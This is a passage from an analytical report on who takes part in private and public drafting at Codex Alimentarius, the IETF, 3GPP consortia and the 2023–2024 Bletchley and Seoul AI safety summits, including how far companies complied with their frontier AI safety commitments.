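The agenda may have contributed to this. In 2016 the labelling proposal appeared under "Other Business and Future Work". A consumer group complained that many government nutrition specialists had stayed at home because no agenda item dealt with nutrition. The meeting's report did not include the complaint.

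Costa Rica and New Zealand chaired the electronic working group that drafted the guidelines. The main dispute was over warnings such as "high in sugar". Industry groups called them alarmist and wanted labels to mention good nutrients too, while consumer groups wanted the guidelines to endorse warnings explicitly. The working group and the committee reported 12 countries in favour of including warnings and 14 against, among them the EU.

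The final text allows symbols, graphics and words about a food's overall nutritional value or its nutrients, and requires "scientifically valid consumer research". It does not confirm that warnings are acceptable, and it omits some industry groups' demand that labels be non-discriminatory. It excludes infant formula and some other special products, and leaves further exclusions to each country, as industry and several governments wanted for sports foods.

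Boatwright and colleagues conclude that commercial interests had disproportionate influence, but their figures are better evidence of unequal presence than of unequal influence on the text. They acknowledge that Codex reports often omit the names of those who took a position, which makes it hard to trace how arguments affected the outcome. The exclusion of formula is a good example, because both manufacturers and breastfeeding campaigners wanted it. Manufacturers of special dietary foods worried that labels might discriminate against their products, while the campaigners worried that a favourable label might help to advertise formula.

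*Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, Castro and colleagues, 2022) examines the 11 sessions from 2009 to 2019 at which another committee revised the standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for older babies. Of the 189 Codex members, 134 attended at least once, but only 37 came to nine or more sessions. Thirty of those 37 delegations included people from the private sector, who on average made up 73 per cent of France's delegation and 68 per cent of Germany's. About 60 per cent of the 67 observer organisations were business associations. Nestlé belonged to all 22 member associations of the industry body that spoke for baby food makers.

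Public institutions still supplied 58 per cent of all participants over the period, and industry's 42 per cent was close to an earlier researcher's figure for 1989 to 1991. The Commission adopted the revised standard in 2023, after more than ten years of work. The EU, the United States and four other countries recorded reservations, mainly about references to WHO texts, whether the products count as breast-milk substitutes, and vitamin A levels. Governments with many industry representatives in their delegations evidently did not get everything they wanted.

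### The case for industry's presence

Codex cannot set sensible limits on an additive without information from companies about how they use it and in what amounts. At the Hong Kong meeting, the EU pointed out that the amounts of carotenoids, a group of colourings, reported to the scientific panel differed significantly from the maximum amounts proposed to the committee. Australia and the United States replied that the panel needed typical amounts, while the committee was setting upper limits. The EU also wanted companies to deliver new data sooner than December 2025, but several observers asked for time to collect it, and the committee kept the date. Because the committee needed their data, the companies had some control over the timetable.

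Codex also circulates its texts for comment, and members and observers may join its working groups. Health specialists interviewed for *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling* criticised how Codex balances trade and health, but interviewees consistently regarded it as an appropriate place to discuss front-of-pack labels. Even with open access, industry was overrepresented in the labelling working group, according to a World Cancer Research Fund report cited in *Who influences nutrition policy space using international trade and investment agreements*.

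Observers have no vote, so governments remain responsible for the decisions. This is a good answer to criticism of the observer seats, but a weaker one to criticism of the national delegations, which do vote and where company employees sit as advisers. Boatwright and colleagues found that Costa Rica, Mozambique and Malaysia had at times sent only industry representatives. Governments choose their own delegates, so fixing this is largely up to them.

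### Money, online meetings and published drafts

Codex set up a trust fund in 2003 to bring more people from low-income countries to its meetings. Silva and colleagues report that it financed about 90 representatives, but they found that richer countries still participated more. Almost half of African countries attended fewer than three of the 11 sessions on formula. An average of three low-income countries attended each meeting of the labelling committee, although there were 31 in the world in 2016. The gap might have been wider without the fund, but neither study tests this. Paying for travel also does not change who is in a delegation, and poorer countries' delegations contained fewer health officials than those of richer countries.

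When the labelling committee met online in 2021, participation rose by about 50 per cent for most types of participant, but not for civil society groups. The full Commission also met online that year and adopted more than 400 pesticide limits, a record, according to USDA (2021). Contested subjects were harder to settle online. The veterinary committee could not resolve its dispute over zilpaterol, while the additives committee made progress on old disputes once delegates could talk in the corridors again. Online sessions bring in more people but seem to reduce the private bargaining that produces compromises.

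Codex tries to publish working papers two months before a session but sometimes misses this deadline. At a 2023 meeting on procedure, several documents arrived late, which USDA (2023) said left members too little time to consider them. In 2025 the committee on procedure agreed on firmer rules and sent them to the Commission for adoption. Leprêtre reports that the rules require working papers three months before a session, translations two months before, and published reports from working groups that meet alongside a session.

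Early drafts should help small delegations prepare, but they do not show who asked for a change. Codex reports usually summarise views without attributing them to delegations. The procedure committee is reviewing its rules for electronic and physical working groups. The United States, which chairs the additives working groups, leads this review with help from Spain and Panama. The committee planned to discuss it at a session in late 2026 or early 2027.

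## Technical standards bodies: side meetings, company alliances and small drafting groups

Codex delegates negotiate on behalf of governments, even when company employees sit in their delegations, but in many technical standards bodies engineers and companies write the text themselves. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standards the internet runs on, has written advice on side meetings and keeps a public archive of its drafts. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes standards for mobile phone networks, has let economists test whether companies gain influence in a committee by meeting outside it.

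### How a draft becomes an internet standard

The IETF started in 1986 as a forum mainly for academic and government researchers. It has participants rather than members, so it has no list of eligible voters, and it does not vote. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) describes how the IETF develops a standard. Participants who see a problem form a working group. Anyone can then post a proposal (an Internet-Draft) to a public archive. The proposal's authors revise it as the group discusses it by email and at three meetings a year.

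When the chair of the working group thinks the group agrees, the chair issues a "last call" for comments. A steering group of about 20 experienced participants then asks the whole IETF for comments, reviews the draft and decides whether to publish it. The IETF calls its published documents Requests for Comments (RFCs), although the main comment period ends before publication.

An RFC can be a standard or only informational. In a standard, words such as "must", "should" and "may" show how binding each feature is. IETF standards are voluntary and have no deadlines, but engineers can test feature by feature whether a product follows them, so compliance is easier to check than with most of the climate decisions described earlier. Drafters also have less room for vague wording, because two computers cannot exchange data if their makers have read the text differently.

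### Rough consensus

*Working Group Guidelines* (Bradner, 1998) sets out the rules that working groups still follow. They decide by "rough consensus", meaning that the dominant view prevails even if some participants disagree. Support from 51 per cent is not enough, while 99 per cent is more than enough. The chair judges whether the group has reached rough consensus, sometimes by asking each side in turn to hum.

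In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) objected that percentages encourage chairs to count heads. Resnick wrote that a chair should look for objections that the group has not answered. The chair should ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" rather than whether everyone likes it, and then ask the objectors for their reasons. The group may accept an objection and change the draft, or persuade the objector that the problem is tolerable. Otherwise, the chair can still declare rough consensus if the group has seriously considered the objection and has a good reason for rejecting it. The objector should receive an explanation and can appeal.

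Suppose an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y. The group agrees, but it already has a lot of working code similar to X and thinks an untested protocol is riskier. The chair can move on because the group has answered the objection. Resnick argues that even a proposal with five supporters and a hundred opponents might have rough consensus.

Patricia Espinosa told Bolivia at Cancún that it could not veto the wishes of 193 other parties. Under Resnick's test, the number would not have mattered, and she would have had to explain why the conference was rejecting Bolivia's arguments about warming and patents. Explaining this is harder when the parties disagree about fairness as well as facts.

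Resnick's document is not binding. Salz's (2026) draft revision of the working group rules drops the sentence about 51 and 99 per cent but keeps the statement that the dominant view should generally prevail, so it moves only partway towards Resnick's position.

Resnick also rejects "horse-trading", in which two people agree to drop their serious objections to each other's proposals. Trade negotiators often make such deals and may all benefit, but when engineers do so, both faults stay in the standard. The IETF's rules on side meetings fit this view because they let people develop ideas in private but leave decisions to the open group.

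### Side meetings before a working group exists

People who want a new working group often start with a "birds of a feather" session, or BOF, where other participants can judge the idea. An area director, who oversees one technical field, has to approve the session. A topic normally gets only one BOF, so proponents have good reason to prepare. They used to do this at informal gatherings that participants jokingly called "bar BOFs".

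By 2012 these informal gatherings, known as bar BOFs, had become hard to tell apart from official sessions. In *Considerations for Having a Successful "Bar BOF" Side Meeting* (RFC 6771), Eggert and Camarillo (2012) complained of classroom seating, long slide presentations, queues at microphones and even formal calls for consensus. Some people at one gathering believed they were attending a real working group, and incorrect press announcements followed. Some newcomers thought a bar BOF was a compulsory step before an official one. Eggert and Camarillo recommended the name "side meeting" to make clear that such gatherings were unofficial.

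RFC 6771, "Considerations for Having a Successful 'Bar BOF' Side Meeting", advises organisers to invite only the people needed to develop the proposal. Public announcements attract "tourists", who come to learn about the subject and can turn the discussion into a tutorial. An organiser who does announce a meeting could reserve a restaurant table, ask volunteers how they would contribute, and choose among them. Large groups also tend to widen a proposal, because each person wants to add a favourite topic, and a wider proposal is harder to get approved. A badly run large meeting may convince the rest of the IETF that an idea is not worth pursuing.

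This argument openly favors leaving people out, and it depends on what happens afterwards. Eggert and Camarillo stress that the IETF judges new work on its technical merits and on whether enough people will do it, so a crowded side meeting gives a proposal no advantage. An area director's attendance does not count as endorsement. Similarly, when the chair of an existing working group calls an unofficial "ad hoc session", those present can discuss the group's business but cannot decide any of it.

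Even so, the people in the restaurant set part of the agenda. They choose how to frame the problem, and everyone else reacts to their proposal. Nobody records the ideas they discard, so this kind of agenda setting is as hard to observe as the nondecisions that Bachrach and Baratz described. Outsiders are at less of a disadvantage than in a green room, because there is usually no negotiated package yet and other participants can post their own drafts.

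A noisy bar or restaurant may also exclude people. Eggert and Camarillo accept that participants with hearing difficulties, or whose first language is not English, may struggle to follow the conversation, and they suggest finding somewhere quiet. They also recommend conference calls, email, and meeting at events for network operators or researchers, who may know things about the problem that IETF regulars do not.

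### Booking a side meeting in 2026

The current rules are more open than Eggert and Camarillo's advice. According to the IETF's *Side meetings and private meetings*, each IETF meeting has two rooms for public side meetings, one for 40 people and one for about 15, and people can join either by video. Organisers must let any registered participant attend for free. They submit a title, a detailed description and the relevant technical area, and IETF staff approve requests in the order they arrive. Booking opens only after the IETF publishes its final agenda, so that organisers can avoid clashes. For the IETF's 127th meeting, booking opened on 23 October 2026.

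IETF side meetings may leave little record, because the IETF does not require an attendance list and organisers may record the discussion only if everyone present agrees. For an earlier meeting in San Francisco, the IETF also told participants to keep working group business in the scheduled sessions.

Private meetings have no such conditions. Participants can hold them anywhere and invite anyone. They can also pay for a room at the venue, although the host, the sponsors and the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, have priority until two weeks before the meeting. An organiser who wants to keep people out can therefore avoid the public rooms. The openness rule gives outsiders a better chance of hearing about new ideas, but it cannot stop companies from agreeing on a position in private.

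### Design teams and the mailing list

Some drafting may remain private even after a working group exists. Bradner's guidelines allow "design teams", which can have closed membership and meet in private. A team can be anything from a few people talking in a hallway to experts whom the chair appoints to settle a dispute. The full working group can approve, change or reject whatever a team produces.

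A friends-of-the-chair group at a climate conference has a similar role, but the other delegations may get its text when it is almost too late to change it. IETF working groups have more time, because authors should post documents at least two weeks before a session and a last call normally lasts another two weeks.

Decisions made in the room must go back to the mailing list if its subscribers have not discussed the subject or had agreed on something significantly different. People who cannot afford to travel can therefore object in writing before the decision becomes final. Chairs must also publish minutes that list the attendees, so outsiders can find out who was at an official session.

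The mailing list does not make absent participants fully equal. In Bradner's example, if 100 people agree in a meeting and a few people on the list disagree, the chair should treat the decision as confirmed after allowing enough time to consider the objections. The Salz draft keeps this example, but under Resnick's approach a single unanswered technical objection from someone who did not attend could reopen the question.

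Chairs can also reject or postpone comments that repeat an old argument, make a minor point about a settled issue, come before the group has opened the topic, or fall outside the group's charter. This stops persistent writers from blocking progress and gives the chair power over the agenda. Bradner notes that most list subscribers do not participate actively. The right to change a design team's draft is a weaker check on the team if only a few people have the time and expertise to read the draft closely.

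### How commercial conflict slowed the committees

The IETF's habits developed when fairly little money depended on its decisions. Private-sector employees made up roughly half of its participants in 1993 and over 80 per cent by 2001, and by then companies had products to protect. Microsoft and AOL, for example, submitted rival proposals to a working group on instant messaging while they were competing for that market.

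Simcoe models how such conflicts cause delay. Each committee member sponsors a design, and the designs improve over time, so some waiting is useful. In each round, the member with the best design proposes it and may offer concessions, such as a technical change or a cheap patent licence. The committee adopts the design only if every member accepts. The member whose design is adopted gains a private benefit, perhaps because its products already use the design.

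In a simple example with invented numbers, two firms propose designs in rounds. Taking part in a round lowers each firm's payoff by 2, and the better design in that round is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100. When the firms adopt a design, each gains a payoff equal to the design's quality, and the firm that sponsored it gains 30 more.

Suppose first that the winner can share its gain in cash. The firms should then accept any design of quality 80 or more. If they have a design of quality 80, another round would cost them 4 in total. It has a 20 per cent chance of producing a better design, which would be worth 10 more on average to each firm, so the expected benefit to the two firms is also 4. They need five rounds on average to find an acceptable design, and its average quality is 90. Each firm can expect 95, which is 90 plus half of the winner's 30, minus 10 for its share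 of the cost of five rounds.

If the winner can offer nothing, the other firm compares the proposed design with its own chance of winning later and refuses any design with a quality below 90. Agreement takes ten rounds on average. The adopted design is better, with an average quality of 95, but each firm pays 20 for the ten rounds and can expect only 90, so both are worse off.

To look for this effect, Simcoe used IETF archives of drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. For each draft, he measured the share of email domains on the working group's list that belonged to commercial organisations, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Simply comparing this ratio with delay could mislead, because companies might be drawn to technically harder subjects. Simcoe therefore used informational and experimental RFCs as a control group. They go through the same publication process,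 often in the same working group, but do not carry the IETF's endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them.

Standards took an average of 774 days from first draft to publication, compared with 595 for the control documents. The gap widened as the commercial share rose. The table shows the extra delay for each percentage-point rise in that share, as estimated by different methods, and the implied delay for a 30-point rise, roughly the change during the 1990s.

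| Method | Extra days per percentage point | Delay from a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison with the control group | 7.8 | About 8 months |
| Only standards and control documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | About 7 months |
| Comparison within the same working groups | 5.4 | About 5 months |
| Standards alone, without a control group | 4.2 | About 4 months |
| Correction for drafts that may have changed track | 12.3 | About 12 months |

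All five estimates are in the same direction, though their sizes differ considerably. The last one addresses a weakness in the control group. When a proposed standard meets fierce opposition, its authors can publish it as an informational document instead, and its long delay then counts in the wrong group. The Link-Local Multicast Name Resolution Protocol, for example, went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before the IETF published it as an informational document. IETF authors can keep precise wording by giving up the endorsement, whereas climate negotiators with the same problem might settle for vaguer wording.

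The effect was strongest for standards close to applications, where companies were developing new products, and weaker for the older underlying protocols. This fits the explanation that companies were fighting over private gains. Simcoe's other measure of conflict, the number of patents held by companies with proposals before a working group, had no clear effect once he compared standards with the control documents.

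Drafts with authors from universities or non-profit organisations were delayed by a further five months or slightly more in the main comparison. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to bargain with. They usually worked on only one or two standards, so they could not give way in one committee in return for support in another, and they could not offer large companies an exchange of patent licences. When drafts were compared within the same working groups, the gap fell to about three months and was no longer statistically significant. If Simcoe is right, people outside industry could attend every meeting and still find it harder to get a text adopted.

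Simcoe's model raises a difficulty for the IETF's principles, because some of the concessions that speed up agreement look like the horse-trading that Resnick rejects. A cheap patent licence helps everyone who uses the standard, but an agreement to stop objecting to a flawed proposal may not. Simcoe measured delay rather than meetings or technical quality, so it is unclear from his figures whether companies traded concessions privately or whether the slower standards were better.

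### Company alliances around 3GPP

Companies in the mobile phone industry also meet in private consortia that develop or promote particular wireless technologies. These caucuses last longer than a dinner during an IETF week. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, examined whether consortium membership helped companies in the official committees of 3GPP.

Comparing members with non-members would not answer this, because companies that join consortia may already be larger or more active. Leiponen followed companies over time and used two changes in the industry, the merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms. Such events change a company's contacts without the company choosing each new contact for its influence in 3GPP. They are imperfect experiments, because companies may support a merger that they expect to help them in the committees.

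Companies that took part in consortia contributed more to new technical specifications. Contacts made in consortia also helped companies with change requests, which are proposals to amend a specification already in progress. All the companies on a 3GPP committee can see a specification, but those that have already discussed it with their peers seem to find it easier to amend.

Delcamp and Leiponen (2014), in *Innovating standards through informal consortia*, looked at an earlier stage, when companies were still developing their technology. They combined membership data from 32 wireless consortia between 2000 and 2005 with patents essential to UMTS, a third-generation mobile phone standard. An essential patent covers an invention that anyone following the standard must use. Patents cite earlier inventions, which gives some idea of whose work a company built on.

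Companies connected through informal, technically oriented consortia were significantly more likely to cite each other's patents in later essential patents. Delcamp and Leiponen treat this as evidence that consortia help their members coordinate innovation. However, companies may join the same consortium because they already work on similar technology, in which case they would cite each other anyway. Citations are also an indirect measure of influence, because they show which companies' inventions are related but not who persuaded the committee to adopt them.

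Such coordination can be useful. Companies that settle their differences beforehand may bring the committee a design that works with other members' products, and Simcoe's results suggest that open disagreement slows the process. But companies outside the consortium may find that several competitors already support a design when the official discussion starts, and they may have to pay for licences to use it.

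Leiponen concludes that a company that wants to influence its industry should take part in both the formal committees and the consortia where its peers align their positions. Leiponen also concludes that policymakers should make sure that consortia remain open to everyone in the industry and that fees do not keep out small companies. Otherwise, a small company may be able to attend the official committee but not afford the meetings where others prepare for it.

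### Checks on private drafting

The main difference between these bodies is what can happen to a private group's text after it leaves the room.

| Private group | Who chooses the participants | What happens to its text |
|---|---|---|
| Side meeting over dinner during an IETF week | The organisers | Its authors can post a draft, which has no official standing |
| IETF design team | The chair, an area director or the team itself | The working group can approve, change or reject it |
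| Industry consortium around 3GPP | The consortium, under its own membership terms | Members bring proposals and change requests to the official committees |
| Friends of the chair at a UN climate conference | The chair | The chair passes it to the parties, who can block it but may have little time to change it |

The IETF has the clearest checks because, under its rules, a design team cannot decide anything and other participants have a public place to object. Simcoe could also date every draft and revision from the IETF's public archives, whereas Codex reports often omit who asked for a change. But the archives do not show what companies agreed beforehand. A consortium leaves even less of a record than the industry delegates at Codex, whose names at least appear on participant lists.

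Companies that agree on a position before a meeting have more influence if the chair counts supporters than if the chair follows Resnick and asks whether the group has answered each objection. In a count, ten allied companies outnumber a lone opponent ten to one. Under Resnick's approach, the ten have made only one argument, and one engineer with a better argument can stop them. His approach protects outsiders better, but it depends on a chair who understands the technology and is willing to rule against most of the participants.

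## Bletchley Park 2023 and Seoul 2024: invitation-only AI safety summits

The British government chose every guest at the AI Safety Summit, which it held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, whereas anyone can join an IETF mailing list and object to a draft. The summit had no members and no earlier decisions to respect. It covered "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. Britain and South Korea repeated the format in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish safety rules for their models by a fixed date.

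### About 100 guests

UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports why the summit was kept small, according to Matt Clifford, one of its leading planners. Bletchley Park is a small venue, and the government wanted a tightly focused meeting. The 100 or so attendees would be split roughly between cabinet ministers, company heads, academics and civil society representatives. Many start-ups and investors had asked to come, but the government would admit only companies "building the most powerful models". Clifford said the aim was to put those companies under proper scrutiny, not to "pull up the drawbridge".

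That is a good reason to invite the largest developers, but it does not explain why so few others could attend to scrutinise them. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the guests would be people and organisations "who have already done thinking in this area". This criterion favoured those who already had the money and staff to work on frontier AI.

The published guest list for Bletchley Park had 40 companies and related organisations, half of them headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list also included several critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The governments were more geographically diverse, with 28 countries and the EU taking part, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

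In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), Hall and Ray of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, describe the Global South's representation among non-government guests as "middling at best". Guests from outside government learned a month or less before the Bletchley summit that they could attend, while a British visa took three weeks on average. A researcher in Nairobi with no travel budget could therefore have been invited and still missed the summit.

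Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations representing tens of millions of workers signed it. The signatories, quoted in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), called the summit a "closed door event" and said it concentrated on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted it to address harms people already faced, such as being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan.

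The letter objected to both the guest list and the agenda, and the second complaint is harder to resolve by inviting more people. Critics who did attend made a similar point about the agenda. AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* reproduces a statement in which civil society participants at the summit urged governments to prioritize regulating well-established harms. Although they were present, they had to publish their own text to put this view on record.

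### A declaration ready on the first day

Governments published the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's opening day, so officials must have settled nearly all its wording before their ministers arrived. Leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, normally negotiate summit texts in advance. Guests spent the opening day in closed roundtables, and their comments came too late to change the declaration. The British government published the chairs' summaries of the themes and main points discussed.

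A minister later told Parliament that participants had "expressed a range of views" about which risks should come first (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The declaration, however, gives priority to frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the issues that need attention and calls all of them "critically important", but the only agenda it sets is for frontier AI. Under that agenda, governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop policies in light of them.

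The host's choice of topic thus decided which concerns led to further work. It probably also made agreement easier. Hall and Ray suggest that distant risks unite 27 countries more easily than "fractious, seemingly intractable challenges" such as election disinformation and copyright. They add that American technology companies had helped turn attention towards catastrophic risk. They see the companies' engagement as useful, because rules are unlikely to work without it, but also as an obstacle to discussing nearer problems.

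The Bletchley Declaration is weak as a set of commitments. It sets no targets, and the only date in it is the governments' hope of "meeting again in 2024", which they did. Its value was political, because China and the United States both signed its warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" at a time when they agreed on little else.

The countries present also welcomed a British plan for a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel from the participating countries. An interim version of the report appeared in time for the Seoul summit, so outsiders could see that the organisers had kept this promise.

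### The smaller meeting on the second day

Sunak chaired the second day's main meeting, for what Britain called "a small group of like-minded senior representatives". The G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU took part, together with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. None of the African or Latin American governments that had signed the declaration a day earlier was listed as a participant.

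China's part in that day is still unclear. Its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, had joined the public opening but did not appear in the handshakes or the group photograph on the second day. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), the ministry then said he had been in the ministerial meeting. Hall and Ray also place Wu in the closed leaders' meetings. By contrast, *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that the hosts of both summits invited China only to the ministers' part.

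Britain would not comment on individual countries. Its deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that at some sessions of like-minded countries "it might not be appropriate for China to join". British lawmakers had criticised the decision to invite China, so the government had a domestic reason to keep Wu out of the pictures. Wu was also junior to the other participants, which may also explain his absence from them. China did not endorse the day's result, and its ministry declined to say why.

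That result was a coalition text on testing new models, like the one that States 60 and 80 could sign in the four-state model. It covered the home governments of most leading developers but not China. In the full wording, published in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, before and after release. Governments said they would invest in their own testing capacity "depending on their circumstances" and would "plan to" share results with countries where a model was in use, if they could do so safely.

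The companies accepted responsibility for safety testing, but none promised in the statement to hand over a model. The minister went further in a report to Parliament a week later, saying the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next versions of their models.

This difference mattered when people asked whether companies had kept their word. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) recalls that Politico found in April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute the pre-release access they had agreed to. Yet the published statement names ten companies, not four, and sets no deadline. A company could reply that its next generation of models was not ready, and outsiders could not easily prove otherwise. Britain did launch the institute as its own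 contribution to the understanding.

### Seoul: sixteen companies and a deadline

The Seoul summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, kept the two-level format. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, led an online session for the smaller group of governments and selected companies, which described the safety measures they had taken since Bletchley. The wider group of ministers met in person the next day. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

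The most important text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from neither meeting. As the Seoul talks were starting, the UK government announced that it and South Korea had secured the commitments from 16 companies, so the bargaining must have been over by then. In the weeks before, the hosts had approached companies, including several Chinese ones, as Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). Zhipu was the only one of these Chinese companies to sign. The other signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

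The commitments covered only companies that signed, so a company that disliked the text could stay out but could not block the others. None had the veto that Bolivia claimed at Cancún. The text also gave signatories considerable discretion. Each would assess the risks of its models before release and "as appropriate, before and during training", and set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Each would also publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it identifies and limits severe risks, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders can check some of these commitments much more fully than others.

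| What each company promised | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Look for the document |
| To set thresholds for intolerable risk | Read the framework, though each company chose its own thresholds |
| To assess its models against the thresholds | Rely on what the company or official testers disclose |
| Not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risks enough | Very difficult, since a company need not announce a model it has abandoned |

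One company might treat a model as too dangerous once it gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, and another only once the model could plan the whole attack. Both could keep their promise to set a threshold, but the first would stop much earlier. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that governments agreed in the Seoul ministers' statement to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, which might have narrowed this gap. But the companies had no common standard to adopt when they signed.

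### What the companies did

By the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, had assessed all 16 companies that made commitments in Seoul. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the group's Seoul Commitment Tracker found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them, and six had fallen short.

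The Midas Project's tracker (2025) listed Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not met every part of the Seoul commitments. A company could publish a framework and still fail this test because of the framework's contents, and the ratings are one campaign group's judgement. The Seoul commitments could be graded this way, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, because they specified which companies would publish what document and by when.

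Some companies published their policies after the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. By then, 20 companies had signed the commitments. METR's list included Meta and xAI but not Mistral AI, Zhipu or Samsung. Signatories faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

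METR's count measures how many companies have published a framework, which is little evidence of whether a framework would stop a dangerous release. Every policy that METR studied for its first report, in August 2024, used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger protection. The December 2025 version had to account for several companies' updated policies. A company that sets its own thresholds can change them, and an outsider who compares only the newest documents may miss a weakened promise. Comparing each version with the previous one is therefore a better check than counting companies.

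By then the frameworks were no longer purely voluntary. METR's update also covers the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025) that the EU code built on commitments from the summits. If so, Seoul influenced companies partly through lawmakers, who could require frameworks from developers that had ignored the original promise.

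### Did the small format produce these results?

In an Oxford memo, Velasco and colleagues credit the summits' achievements to their "unique format, regular schedule, and ability to secure concrete commitments". The organisers had a fair argument for keeping the meetings small, because only a few companies could train frontier models and nearly all those whose behaviour had to change could attend. Their chief executives could also talk directly to heads of government, and Velasco and colleagues write that this strengthened the companies' safety teams.

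Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's main authors, led the British government's work on Bletchley and was its co-lead negotiator for Seoul. Another contributor works at Google DeepMind. They know the process well and have an interest in its reputation. The memo appeared on 3 February 2025, a week before the deadline and before anyone knew how many companies would comply.

The timing weakens the case for the invitation-only format. METR reports that companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. This was before Bletchley too, but after Britain had announced that summit in June. In the run-up to Bletchley, the government published a paper on good safety practice, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI released safety policies in response. The government got these documents by asking publicly as the summit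 approached, before the closed meetings began. The Seoul announcement even allowed for companies that had already published a framework.

Some companies would thus have published frameworks without Seoul, and for them the commitments mostly meant that others would publish too. For companies that had no framework, the common deadline probably mattered more. Velasco and colleagues similarly note that governments could ask for frameworks in Seoul because another summit was already scheduled. However, governments can also announce a deadline publicly, without a closed meeting.

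Comparing the companies gives mixed evidence. Nine took part in the closed session at Bletchley, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one, and seven of them were on METR's list by December 2025. That is a high share, but these were also the largest developers, with the most staff to write such a document and the most attention from governments. Mistral AI attended the session but was not on the list, while Cohere, Naver, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had all published without attending the session.

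The promises were also easy to make. Signatories set their own thresholds and faced no inspections or fines. This may explain why 16 companies from four regions signed so quickly, and why ten of them had not fully complied nine months later. If the closed talks had built strong mutual trust, more companies would probably have met the deadline. A stricter text might have attracted fewer signatures and better compliance, but the hosts did not try one.

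Political conditions were unusually favourable in late 2023. Public concern about AI had grown quickly after the release of ChatGPT, President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before Bletchley, and the United Nations had just launched an AI advisory body. A larger and more open summit might have done nearly as well that month. The Paris summit of 2025 was much larger, but its host, agenda and political climate were also different, so comparing it with Bletchley cannot isolate the effect of size.

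In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed domestic AI Safety Commitments organised by an industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance. Singer finds that some of the wording matches the Seoul text and concludes that Seoul probably inspired it directly. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models, but less on thresholds that companies must not cross. Chinese companies were thus willing to make similar promises when their own government's institutions asked. This suggests that who convened the companies mattered at least as much as the meeting itself, and that a good text can influence companies that never joined the talks.

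The small format was probably most useful for reaching agreements quickly and getting rival governments to attend. It allowed Britain to agree a declaration with China, and a text on testing with a group that excluded China, in two days, though officials had prepared for much longer. There is little evidence that the small format made companies more likely to keep their promises.

### The Oxford proposals for later summits

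Velasco and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford, also examine how the summits should choose guests and topics. Until then the host had decided both. Each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities, so a subject could disappear when the host changed. Velasco and colleagues define participation as both who attends and who can shape agreements, which is close to the first two steps of inclusion used in this report.

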